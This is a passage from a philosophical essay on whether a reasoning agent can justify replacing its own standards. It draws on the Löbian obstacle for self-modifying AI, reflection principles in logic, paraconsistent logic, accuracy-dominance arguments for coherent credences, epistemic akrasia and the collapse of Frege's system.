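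In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this into a problem about action. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved, in T, that the action will either achieve its goal or make no difference. This rule also applies to building a successor. The parent agent can inspect the successor's design and prove that it, too, will act only on proofs in T. But the parent isn't supposed to know which actions the successor will take, because a successor whose every move it could predict would hardly be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later wrote a technical report on it, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015).

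The parent can prove that T proves every action of the successor to be safe, but it needs to prove that every action is in fact safe. That requires inferring A from □A for actions it hasn't examined, which Löb's theorem rules out. The parent therefore won't build an agent that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver adapts the problem to a simpler case, in which a machine that reasons in a theory T builds an assistant to prove theorems in T. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, and so knows that T proves A, but it can't conclude A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof is valid. The same problem arises without an assistant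 if the machine finds a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A itself is too long for any machine to write out.

Weaver showed that it isn't enough to tell the machine to treat a proof of □A as being as good as a proof of A. Let A(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can prove that every A(n) is provable, because either n encodes no such proof, which a calculation confirms, or it does encode one, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. But "A(n) holds for every n" is Con(T), which T can't prove, so the instruction doesn't let the machine assert the general rule even though it knows it could prove each case. The machine might also prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either part. Either part seems to justify acting on A, but the instruction doesn't cover the combination.

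The machine also can't simply cross out every □. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Removing the references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

### Weaker successors, and two ways to avoid them

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can build one that uses T₂, which can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T, and then the process stops. This is the reverse of self-improvement, because each agent can prove less than the one that built it. For example, T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent, but T₂ doesn't.

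Starting with a stronger theory only delays this. An agent could begin with the theory that combines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, but its successor would have to use a particular member of the series, say T₅₀₀, which leaves 500 further generations. Logicians can extend the series beyond all the finite stages, numbering the new stages with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

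Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to stop the decline. One uses an endless series of theories, each of which asserts that the next is sound. Without restriction, this is inconsistent, because the initial theory can convert any of its own proofs into a proof in the next theory by raising all the indices by one, and so it ends up asserting its own soundness. They therefore made theory number n assert its successor's soundness only on the condition that n does not encode a contradiction in ZF, the standard set theory, which is much stronger than PA. The theory can check this condition for any particular n but can't prove that it holds for every n, which blocks the conversion. The drawback is that the initial theory proves that the condition fails for some n, so an agent that used it would believe ZF to be inconsistent, which very few mathematicians do.

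The other method, parametric polymorphism, adds to the theory a symbol k for an unspecified whole number. If k is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves is true once k − 1 replaces k. A parent whose successor has proved an action safe for k steps can therefore conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. Parent and successor use the same theory. Its designers know that k can be as large as they like, but the agent doesn't know this and can't even prove that k is positive. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe in a countdown from an unspecified number.

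Neither method was meant as a design for a real AI. Yudkowsky wrote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the paper did not claim this Gödelian difficulty would block AI. He compared the research to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which shows that one understands the game but doesn't produce a practical chess program.

### Ten dollars to die

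When Beckstead asked for a concrete case, Christiano described an agent that can kill itself in exchange for $10. Suppose the agent chooses whichever option has the best outcome it can guarantee by proof. If it accepts tonight, its cause receives $10. If it refuses, it will do work worth $1,000 tomorrow, but it will also have a button that destroys the Earth, a loss we can put at a trillion dollars. It will press the button if and only if it proves that pressing is best.

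Pressing is not best, and the agent can prove this tonight, but it can't prove that it won't press. That would require proving that T never proves "pressing is best". An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof that T fails to prove even one statement would also prove that T is consistent, and the agent can't prove that. If it carries on, it can't guarantee anything better than losing a trillion dollars, so it takes the $10.

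Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, described much the same case but thought the problem came from making decisions purely on proofs and had little to do with self-modification. The arithmetic supports his view. An agent that gives itself one chance in ten billion of pressing the button expects to lose $100 as a result, so it values carrying on at about $900 and turns down the $10. The agent in the example also doesn't rewrite anything, since it only has to predict what it will do tomorrow.

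Christiano answered that probabilities soften the impossibility proofs but don't supply a working method. Nobody had yet shown how an agent should assign probabilities to the conclusions of its own later reasoning. (*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), credits Stuart Armstrong with noting that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically.) Dai also argued that an AI that fails at this can't make even the simplest plans, because it can't rule out that its future selves will do something crazy. Anyone who builds a working AI would then have to solve the problem anyway. Fallenstein replied that evolution didn't need extremely high reliability to solve the planning problem for humans, so a machine could plan as well as we do and still go wrong over a very large number of rewrites.

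The example does not depend much on the details of the button. In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a series of agents all use PA, and each must continue, quit or explode. Sensible agents would continue forever. Each agent searches for proofs that an action guarantees some level of utility, starting with the highest level. Whether the series fails for lack of self-trust depends on which levels the agents consider and in what order.

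Dai's objection limits how far the theorem supports Beckstead. The theorem rules out a proof that a stronger theory is safe, but it rules out a justified change only if nothing less than proof can justify one. An agent that insists on proof will kill itself for $10, and hardly anyone would say that such an agent has minimally decent standards.

### What a consistent agent can still prove

The derivation concerned theories that extend the agent's own, but a theory can often certify a weaker one. For example, ZF proves that PA is sound, so an agent that uses ZF can safely hand its arithmetic to a successor that uses PA. This may be worth doing if proofs in PA are easier to search for.

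One theory can prove another consistent even when neither is stronger than the other. A draft of the 2013 paper stated that only stronger theories can prove weaker ones consistent, and a reader corrected it with Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof for PA. Gentzen assigned an ordinal to every supposed proof of a contradiction in PA and showed how to transform any such proof into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA contained a contradiction, one could repeat this for ever. But the ordinals all lie below one called ε₀, and no sequence of them can decrease for ever, so PA contains no contradiction.

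Gentzen's argument needs only a weak theory of step-by-step calculation, called primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), and the principle that descending sequences below ε₀ come to an end. PA can't prove that principle. But PRA with the principle lacks PA's induction for complicated properties, so it can't prove everything that PA proves. An agent that uses Gentzen's theory can therefore prove the consistency of a theory that can prove some things that its own theory can't.

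A proof of consistency establishes less than a proof of soundness, but it is still useful. Suppose PA proves that every number has some property that a calculation can check. If some number lacked the property, the calculation showing this could be turned into a proof in PA, and PA would be inconsistent. So an agent that knows PA is consistent can trust its proofs of all statements of this form. For instance, if PA proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the agent could believe it.

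The certificate's value depends on the axioms behind it. Another participant in the thread proposed Robinson arithmetic, roughly PA without induction, plus the axiom that PA is consistent. This theory certifies PA in one line because it assumes the conclusion. It can't prove all of PA's theorems, since it has only finitely many axioms and no consistent theory of arithmetic with finitely many axioms includes PA. Gentzen, by contrast, gave an argument for PA's consistency, although someone who doubts PA may also doubt the principle about ε₀ that he used.

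But if the agent keeps Gentzen's principle and adds PA, the combined theory extends its present one, and the original derivation applies again. Two consistent theories can't prove each other's consistency either. Someone suggested such a pair in the thread and withdrew it after an objection. Suppose A proves that B is consistent and B proves that A is consistent. If A were inconsistent, B could verify the contradiction by calculation and prove that A is inconsistent. Since B also proves that A is consistent, B would be inconsistent too. This reasoning can be carried out in A, so A proves that if B is consistent, A is too. A also proves that B is consistent, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

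An agent can do better by comparing a new system's risk of contradiction with that of the system it already uses. In 1938 Gödel showed that if ZF is consistent, it remains so when one adds the axiom of choice, which was then controversial. ZF can prove this, so an agent that uses ZF can prove that adopting the axiom adds no new risk of contradiction. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from proofs when he worried about risks that accumulate with each rewrite. An agent that acts only on outright guarantees can't use the result, because it can't prove that ZF is consistent. But an agent that already relies on ZF has good reason to think the larger theory is no less safe. The method doesn't certify every extension, since T can't prove that if T is consistent, then T plus the axiom Con(T) is consistent. If it could, the larger theory would prove its own consistency.

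### Cheap checks and unrelated rewards

An agent can also check its successor's work item by item. For any particular number p and statement A, T proves "if p encodes a proof of A in T, then A". If p encodes such a proof, T can prove A by the same steps, and if it doesn't, T can prove that by calculation. A successor whose theory the agent can't certify may still be useful if its results are easy to check independently. For example, if it proposes a factor of a large number, the agent can check the answer by dividing.

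Self-modifying software can use proofs to check its own changes without running into Gödel's theorem, because a proof that a change preserves some property of a program doesn't have to establish that the theory behind the proof is sound. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that each change a running program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that one can establish properties of the system even though its code keeps changing.

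Line-by-line checking helps least where a stronger theory is most useful. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger theory can enormously shorten the proofs of some statements that the weaker theory also proves. For example, adding Con(T) to T as an axiom gives a one-line proof that no proof of 0 = 1 in T has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. T can prove this too, if T is consistent, but the obvious way is to examine every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which no physical machine could finish.

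Sometimes the agent can get shorter proofs without extra risk. The set theory NBG proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, but some of its proofs are much shorter. ZFC can prove that the two theories agree on these statements. When an agent that uses ZFC sees a short NBG proof of A, a statement about sets, it can conclude that ZFC also proves A (□A), even if the ZFC proof is too long to write out. If its designers let it act on □A as well as on A, as in Weaver's first repair, it can act on that conclusion.

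An agent may also benefit from changing its theory for reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose someone offers an agent $10 to adopt an extra axiom about infinite sets. The agent's only later decision will be which of two sheds to paint, and either job earns $50. The agent can prove in T that it will end up with $60 if it adopts the axiom and $50 if it doesn't, whichever shed the new theory leads it to choose. A consistent agent can therefore prove that changing its fundamental theory will leave it better off, so the no-proof claim is false if "improvement" means a better outcome.

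Beckstead could fairly object that a bribe doesn't improve anyone's *epistemic* standards. But the example shows why the theorem matters only in some situations. The agent can prove that it gains, because nothing it might do tomorrow depends on whether the new theory is sound. If one of the sheds contained the Earth-destroying button, the proof would fail.

### Adding "T is consistent"

Someone who uses PA because she thinks its axioms are true has an excellent reason to think that PA is consistent, since valid rules never lead from true axioms to a falsehood such as 0 = 1. PA doesn't prove Con(PA), so she adds it as a new axiom. She can now prove more than before without giving anything up. If her reason is a good one, the strong inconsistency claim is false, because she has justifiably changed a consistent system of proof. This doesn't refute the weak claim, because she hasn't proved within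 PA that the change is an improvement.

Her reason depends on the old axioms being true; their consistency would not be enough. Let U be PA with the added axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it can't refute this axiom, so U is consistent too. But U proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that U is as well. An agent that uses U and adds "U is consistent" has moved from a consistent theory to an inconsistent one.

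In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if one starts with a theory, adds the axiom that it is consistent, then adds the axiom that the new theory is consistent, and continues past all the finite stages. To specify an infinite stage, one needs a program that lists the earlier ones. Turing found that for every true statement of the form "every number has property P", where a calculation can check whether a given number has P, some choice of program produces a theory that proves the statement. But this program is designed to list the stages correctly unless it finds a counterexample, so one has to know already that the statement is true to know that the program never goes wrong.

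In 1962, Solomon Feferman extended Turing's work by replacing the consistency statement with a stronger axiom, uniform reflection, which states for each formula φ that, for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. He showed that repeating this step can yield every truth of arithmetic, but the information needed to do so is again hidden in the choice of program. To address this, he let a reasoner advance to a new stage only after proving, at an earlier stage, that the new one is properly defined. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) recount in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that Feferman used such progressions to characterise the mathematics implicit in accepting the natural numbers.

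Philosophers now discuss this as implicit commitment, the idea that whoever accepts a theory is committed to further statements that the theory doesn't prove. Łełyk and Nicolai find that two modest assumptions about these commitments are enough to yield uniform reflection. The first is that if a quick calculation can turn every proof in a theory S into a proof of the same conclusion in a theory T, then accepting T brings all the commitments of accepting S. The second is that if a very weak theory can verify that all the numerical instances of a formula are axioms of a given theory, then anyone who accepts the given theory is committed to the formula holding for every number.

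Their argument starts from the fact that, for each p and n, T proves "if p encodes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". Adding all these statements to T as axioms gives a theory that proves nothing new, and a quick calculation turns its proofs into proofs in T, so its commitments are also commitments of T. Because the enlarged theory has every instance as an axiom, those commitments include the generalisation over all p and n, which is uniform reflection for φ.

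Neither assumption achieves this alone. Łełyk and Nicolai show that one could satisfy the assumption about translating proofs without being committed to anything beyond T. For theories with axioms of a standard form, the assumption about generalising adds no new theorems in T's own language. A critic can therefore attack the combination. She might agree that someone who accepts all the instances as axioms should accept the generalisation, but deny that the same holds for someone who can only prove each instance as it comes up.

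Critics of implicit commitment point to the finitist, who accepts reasoning about particular numbers and calculations but rejects any that treats the infinite series of numbers as a finished whole. On William Tait's account, PRA captures what she accepts. Adding uniform reflection to PRA yields all of PA, which goes well beyond finitism. If accepting PRA committed her to uniform reflection, her position would undermine itself, yet it seems stable. The philosopher Walter Dean argued in 2015 that accepting a theory doesn't by itself justify its reflection principles. Nicolai and Mario Piazza replied that some commitments, such as the truth of the axioms, come with any theory one accepts, whereas others depend on one's reasons for accepting it.

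The finitist does little to weaken the counterexample, because her case shows only that someone may accept a theory without being *obliged* to strengthen it by uniform reflection. The strong inconsistency claim is false if anyone is *permitted* to strengthen her theory this way, and a person who uses PA because she believes its axioms is in a good position to do so.

### Did the standards change?

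A better reply for Beckstead's defenders is that PA was never the whole of this person's standards. She also had a habit of accepting the consistency of any theory she believed, and she followed it when she added Con(PA). Her fundamental standards stayed the same and only her list of axioms grew, much as a forecaster who reads a barometer changes her credences without changing her rule for learning.

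Suppose a program could list every statement of arithmetic that she would ever accept, including those she would accept out of habit, and let V be the resulting theory. If V is consistent and meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem, Con(V) is not on the list. But if she recognised V as a description of herself, it seems her habit would lead her to accept Con(V), so she must be unable to recognise it. That is plausible for a human being, who has never seen such a program. A machine might be able to read its own code and identify V. If it then accepted Con(V), it would go beyond everything its old standards allowed, and the defenders could no longer call this a mere application of those standards.

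*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the agent faces no obstacle, because an agent that applies its theory T with confidence must already believe, outside T, that T is sound. This belief covers proofs from any source, including a successor. But if the belief affects what the agent does, the agent is in effect acting on T plus the assumption that T is sound. It can then accept a successor that uses T, but a successor that reasons as the agent now does would use T plus that assumption, and the agent has no corresponding belief that the combination is sound.

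Weaver's 2013 proposal adds part of the missing belief to the theory. He distinguishes truth from assertibility, where a statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow one to infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. A general rule for the reverse inference would affirm every proof in advance, including proofs that used the rule itself. He also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" causes no contradiction. The theory refutes the sentence, and so proves that its negation is assertible, but can't prove that the sentence itself is not assertible.

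Weaver adds these axioms to any theory T that includes PA, together with an axiom stating that the main axioms are assertible. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the theory does not infer that it is consistent from the fact that its consistency is assertible.

Weaver suggests that a machine should act on A whenever it has proved that A is assertible. This rule handles the earlier cases correctly. If the assistant has proved A, then A is assertible. If the machine has proved "A or □A", either part makes A assertible. If it has proved that every A(n) is provable, then each A(n) is assertible, and one of Weaver's axioms makes the general statement assertible. Weaver proves that if T's axioms are true, the enlarged theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never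 proves that such a statement is assertible. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) adds a notion of truth that does allow inference in both directions, and again proves the system consistent. To do this, he has to allow that some grammatically correct sentences are not meaningful.

For designers who are confident in T, this is a good reason to let a machine act on assertible statements. The machine can't reproduce that reason in full, because Weaver's guarantee assumes that T is sound, which the machine can't prove. A machine that started with T alone couldn't have certified the change, because Weaver's theory extends T and a consistent T can't prove such an extension consistent. Someone who already trusts T has to install Weaver's theory.

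## What can an inconsistent agent justify that a consistent one cannot?

An inconsistent agent doesn't need anyone to install a stronger theory for it. If its theory T uses classical logic and proves both A and not-A for some statement A, then T proves every statement, including that every extension of T is sound.

1. T proves A, and therefore "A or B", since an "or" statement is true if either part is.
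2. T also proves not-A, which leaves B as the part that has to be true.
3. So T proves B.

By the principle of explosion, an agent with inconsistent beliefs can prove any claim, including "replacing my standards with N would be an improvement". This is the proof that Beckstead thought only an inconsistent agent could have. But it is worthless, because the same steps also prove that N would be a catastrophe, and they could be used to justify adopting a random number generator as easily as a better statistical theory.

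One useful proof in an inconsistent theory is a written derivation of 0 = 1 from the agent's own axioms. Anyone can check it line by line using only elementary reasoning about strings of symbols. The agent can therefore establish that its whole theory is inconsistent using only a small part of it that nobody doubts. A consistent agent can never have such a derivation. It can at most believe that one exists, as it would if it used PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent.

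### Logics that contain the damage

Many people have contradictory beliefs, but hardly any of them believe everything. Paraconsistent logics are systems of inference in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. In one of the best known, Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (1979), a statement can be both true and false. Suppose A is both and B is only false. Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and not-A is true because A is false. Inferring B from these two statements would lead from truths to a falsehood, so Priest's logic rejects this form of inference.

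An agent that reasons this way may contradict itself about the weather and still be unable to prove that N would be a catastrophe. If it proves that N would be an improvement, the proof may therefore be some evidence that it would. For example, suppose the agent follows an almanac but also has records showing that the almanac does worse than guessing. From the records, it can prove that ignoring the almanac would improve its forecasts. If trusting the almanac were one of its fundamental standards, the agent could prove that changing those standards would improve them. This example supports Beckstead's intuition better than explosion does.

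However, inconsistency adds little to what the agent can justify. Priest's logic accepts only inferences that classical logic also accepts, and any proof uses a finite number of the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs are consistent, as the records may be, a consistent observer who held only those beliefs could give the same proof about the agent. If they aren't, the proof depends on premises that can't all be true unless some contradictions are true. Priest thinks that some are, such as the one that follows from "this sentence is false". But if he is right, an inconsistency isn't necessarily a fault, and finding one doesn't by itself justify changing anything.

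Containing contradictions doesn't free an agent from the Löbian obstacle. Löb's proof uses only conditionals and doesn't require inferring anything from a contradiction, so it still works in paraconsistent logics that keep the ordinary rules for "if", such as those Newton da Costa developed from the 1960s. An agent that uses one of these logics can prove □A → A for every statement A only if it proves every statement, including 0 = 1. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't let it certify a successor that reasons as it does. To escape Löb's theorem, a paraconsistent logic must also weaken the rules for "if". Priest's logic does this by not always allowing one to infer B from A and "if A then B", but an agent without that inference would have trouble using its own proofs.

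### Beliefs that cannot all be true

Even in classical logic, contradictory beliefs let an agent derive any conclusion only if she combines them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a puzzle that Henry Kyburg raised in 1961. A lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Someone who believes every claim with a probability of at least 0.99 will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one ticket will win. These 101 beliefs can't all be true. If it is rational to combine any beliefs that are rational separately, she rationally believes a contradiction. Kyburg rejected that principle, so on his view she can rationally hold all 101 beliefs.

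David Makinson gave an example in 1965 that doesn't depend on a probability threshold. An author believes every statement in his book, but he knows that he has made mistakes before, so he also believes that at least one of the statements is false. He would be no more reasonable if he gave up either that belief or his belief in all the statements.

The lottery player's credences are coherent, since her credences of 0.01 that each ticket will win add up to 1. She could remove the inconsistency by believing only what is certain, but then she would believe very little. So an inconsistency in someone's beliefs doesn't always justify abandoning the standards that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kyburg could still treat small sets of beliefs differently. An inconsistency among a hundred beliefs may be tolerable when one among three is not.

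### A guaranteed improvement

Beckstead's intuition holds best for incoherent credences. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. If it rains, her total squared error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same. With a credence of 0.5 in each, her error would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. She can prove that switching to 0.5 is an improvement without knowing anything about the weather, and she can't use the same arithmetic to prove that it would do harm.

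Her credences are accuracy-dominated, which means that some fixed alternative is closer to the truth however the world turns out. Bruno de Finetti studied dominated forecasts using squared error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, James Joyce extended the idea in 1998 by listing conditions for a measure of inaccuracy and proving that incoherent credences are dominated under any measure that meets them. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a version for any finite list of statements. It applies to every strictly proper measure that varies continuously with the credences and adds up the scores of the individual statements:

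- If a set of credences is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible case.
- If a set of credences is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible case.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result about incoherent credences to measures that don't simply add up the scores.

For squared error, the first part has a geometrical proof. The forecaster's credences form the point (0.6, 0.6). The truth is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between those two points. Her penalty is the square of her distance from the truth. If she moves to the line at right angles, she arrives at (0.5, 0.5). The squared length of this move is 0.02, so by Pythagoras' theorem her penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.5 whether or not it rains. Predd and colleagues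 use the same argument for other measures, with a generalised distance called a Bregman divergence.

The second part follows from strict propriety. If some alternative did at least as well as the forecaster's coherent credences in every case, it would also do at least as well on average, whatever probabilities she used as weights. But when she uses her own probabilities as weights, a strictly proper measure gives her credences a better average than any alternative.

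So for fixed credences, a change can guarantee a gain in accuracy exactly when the old credences are incoherent. The inconsistency claim is true in this sense, without any appeal to explosion. But this holds only if the accuracy measure is strictly proper. If the penalty is plain distance, the forecaster's incoherent credences receive a penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not it rains. Any other pair with a penalty below 1 in one case has a penalty above 1 in the other, so no change guarantees an improvement.

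### Too many replacements

The theorem doesn't determine which credences the forecaster should adopt. If she moves to x for rain and 1 − x for no rain, her penalty is 2(1 − x)² if it rains and 2x² if it doesn't. Both are below 0.52 whenever x is between about 0.49 and 0.51, so every coherent pair in that range dominates her present one. Some incoherent pairs do too, such as 0.55 and 0.55, which has a penalty of 0.505 either way. If she had started with 0.9 and 0.9, any x between about 0.36 and 0.64 would have been a guaranteed improvement. In this example, the range of coherent pairs that would improve on her credences widens as she becomes more incoherent.

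The alternatives can also differ greatly from one another. Predd and colleagues discuss credences in two events, one of which can't happen without the other. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.95 to rain before noon and 0.55 to rain at any time that day. She is incoherent, because any rain before noon is also rain that day. The table compares her penalties with those for two coherent alternatives.

| What happens | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
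|---|---|---|---|
| Rain before noon | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Rain only after noon | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both alternatives beat her present credences in every row. But one assigns a probability of 0.3 to rain starting after noon, and the other assigns it 0. To choose between them, she needs an opinion about afternoon rain, which the theorem doesn't supply.

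Which changes are guaranteed improvements can also depend on the measure of accuracy. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Under squared error, the agent is guaranteed to improve by replacing 0.8 with anything from about 0.684 to 0.707, and 0.4 with whatever makes the total 1. Under another strictly proper measure, the penalty for each statement is the negative logarithm of the credence if the statement is true, and the negative logarithm of 1 minus the credence if it is false. The range for this logarithmic measure is about 0.693 to 0.717. A move to 0.70 is a guaranteed improvement under both measures, but a move to 0.69 is guaranteed only under squared error, and a move to 0.71 only under the logarithmic measure.

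The most sensible repair may not guarantee an improvement. Suppose the first forecaster took her 0.6 for rain from pressure charts and her 0.6 for no rain from an almanac. When she notices the conflict, she realizes that she has good evidence for the charts and none for the almanac. She should presumably keep 0.6 for rain and lower her credence in no rain to 0.4. Her penalty then falls from 0.52 to 0.32 if it rains but rises to 0.72 if it stays dry. Her incoherence proves that something in her method has to change, but she needs her independent reasons for trusting the charts to decide what to change.

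### Standards that condemn their own verdicts

Standards can also conflict without producing a contradiction or incoherent credences. In epistemic akrasia, for example, an agent believes something while also believing that it is irrational to believe it. An akratic agent appears to object to its own standards, so it might seem to have a reason to replace them.

In *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), Titelbaum used the irrationality of akrasia to argue that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves irrational. Suppose someone's situation requires her to believe A but also permits her to believe that rationality forbids believing A. Some fully rational combination of attitudes must then include the belief that rationality forbids believing A. It must also include the belief in A, because that belief is required. But this combination is akratic and therefore irrational, so her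 situation can't permit her to believe that rationality forbids believing A.

Titelbaum extends this to all false beliefs about what rationality requires, as long as the truth can be known without evidence from experience. If he is right, someone with the correct standards can never be rationally persuaded to reject them, however impressive the persuaders are. This supports the no-proof claim for agents whose standards are correct. But Beckstead's guess was about minimally decent standards, which may be far from correct. If an agent's standards are slightly wrong, the argument implies that its confidence in them is a rational mistake, but doesn't help the agent find the mistake.

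Titelbaum also shows how hard it is to locate the fault when sensible rules conflict. Suppose a rule requires someone to believe whatever an authority says, and an authority says that it is irrational to believe anything on testimony. If she follows the rule, she must regard her new belief as irrational. Adding an exception for testimony that contradicts the rule doesn't solve the problem, because the authority could instead say, "Either it is irrational to believe testimony, or you have no hands." This doesn't contradict the rule, so she believes it. She can see that she has hands, so she deduces that it is irrational to believe testimony, which is the conclusion the exception was meant to block.

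None of the three rules she used, about testimony, perception and deduction, undermines itself, but together they lead her to a belief that she must regard as irrational. She knows that at least one of them needs another exception, but she can't tell from the conflict whether to trust authorities less, trust her eyes less or be more careful about deduction.

But akrasia may not always be a fault. Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* discusses an example that Sophie Horowitz adapted from Williamson's unmarked clock. You throw a dart at a board with an invisible grid, and it lands at a grid point p. By looking, you can tell only that it is at p or one of the four neighbouring points, so you give each of these five points a credence of 0.2. Your credence that the dart is at one of the neighbours is then 0.8. But you know that this credence is rational only if the dart is at p. If it were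 at one of the neighbours, your evidence would leave a different set of five points, only one of which is a neighbour of p, and the rational credence would be 0.2. You are therefore 0.8 confident that your credence of 0.8 is irrationally high.

Lowering your credence to 0.2 would be a bad idea. By your own estimate, the expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if you keep 0.8, and 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if you switch. High credence in this claim is rational only when the claim is false, so you can expect an irrational credence to be more accurate. Christensen thinks akrasia is usually irrational only because irrational beliefs are usually inaccurate. If he is right, an agent that disapproves of its own verdicts has a reason to change its standards only if it also has some reason to think the verdicts are inaccurate.

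Titelbaum sets such cases aside because they involve uncertainty about one's evidence, and his argument concerns people who know their situation. For them, the main question is whether rationality can require a belief while their evidence supports a different view about what is rational. Titelbaum denies this because he thinks whatever makes a belief required must also count against any testimony that it is forbidden.

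A looser use of "inconsistent" also threatens to make the inconsistency claim trivial. Demski and colleagues call a decision theory "in some sense inconsistent" if it recommends switching to a different one. Their example is causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an agent a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, which it has filled with $1 million only if it predicted that the agent would leave the clear box behind. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both can only add $1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both and usually finds the closed box empty. But if the agent can rewrite itself before the prediction, causal decision theory recommends switching to a theory that recommends leaving the clear box, because the switch would cause the predictor to put in the million.

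Nothing in this reasoning is contradictory, and the agent's credences can be coherent. Calling the agent inconsistent just because its theory recommends a replacement makes it true by definition that only inconsistent agents have such theories. Newcomb's problem concerns a rule for choosing acts, but the same point applies to epistemic standards. To argue that a method can't recommend a rival, Elga needed more than this label, so he looked for incompatible advice about the same evidence.

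### Galileo and the Cardinal

An agent may also come to doubt its standards because it encounters a rival system that works. In *The Paradox Resolved*, a chapter of *Fear of Knowledge*, Boghossian (2006) found it implausible that we can never know which system of standards is correct, but more plausible that we might be unable to know this once our own system has legitimately come into doubt.

MacFarlane's *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes* explains that Boghossian thinks we may rely on our own standards by default. Nobody can justify deduction without deducing, so if we had to justify our standards first, we could never justify anything. A rival system removes this entitlement only if it is coherent, has an impressive record in the actual world and differs from ours in its fundamental principles. A story about advanced aliens who reject elementary logic doesn't meet these conditions.

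On this view, an agent with consistent standards can have a good reason to doubt them, which counts against the strong inconsistency claim. But if neither its current standards nor the rival ones can be justified over the other once the doubt is legitimate, the agent has no justification for adopting the rival ones.

Boghossian's example is the dispute between Galileo, who used telescope observations to defend the Copernican theory, and Cardinal Bellarmine, who gave great weight to Scripture. Both men relied on observation, deduction and induction. Bellarmine needed his eyes to read the Bible and induction to expect the same words in it tomorrow. Boghossian argued that if Bellarmine had also treated revelation as a fundamental source of beliefs about the heavens, his system would have been incoherent, because he also used his eyes to learn about the heavens. If he instead trusted the Bible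 because of ordinary evidence, his fundamental principles were the same as Galileo's. Either way, Bellarmine would not threaten Galileo's entitlement to his own standards.

MacFarlane objects that this reasoning would also make induction and observation incoherent together, since they sometimes conflict. Each principle supports only a provisional conclusion, and a system is incoherent only if its final conclusions conflict. Someone who accepts revelation might demand many more observations before believing a generalisation that seems to contradict the Bible. MacFarlane adds that a Bayesian could say Bellarmine started with a very high credence in the literal truth of Scripture and, given that starting point, was as justified as Galileo. If Bellarmine's credences were coherent, the dominance theorem offers him no guaranteed improvement.

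This objection applies to the forecaster with the charts and the almanac. Disagreement between her two sources is not a sign of bad standards if she has a settled way of weighing them. She is incoherent only because she copied one number from each source without weighing them against each other.

### The collapse of Frege's system

The best-known inconsistency that forced someone to give up a system of reasoning arose in Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic. He published the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* in 1893. In his system, every condition has an extension, roughly the class of things that satisfy it. Basic Law V states that two conditions have the same extension exactly when the same things satisfy both.

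In June 1902, while the second volume of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If this class is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it isn't a member. If it isn't a member, it meets the condition, so it is. Frege's axioms imply that this class exists, so they imply a contradiction, and by the principle of explosion they imply every statement.

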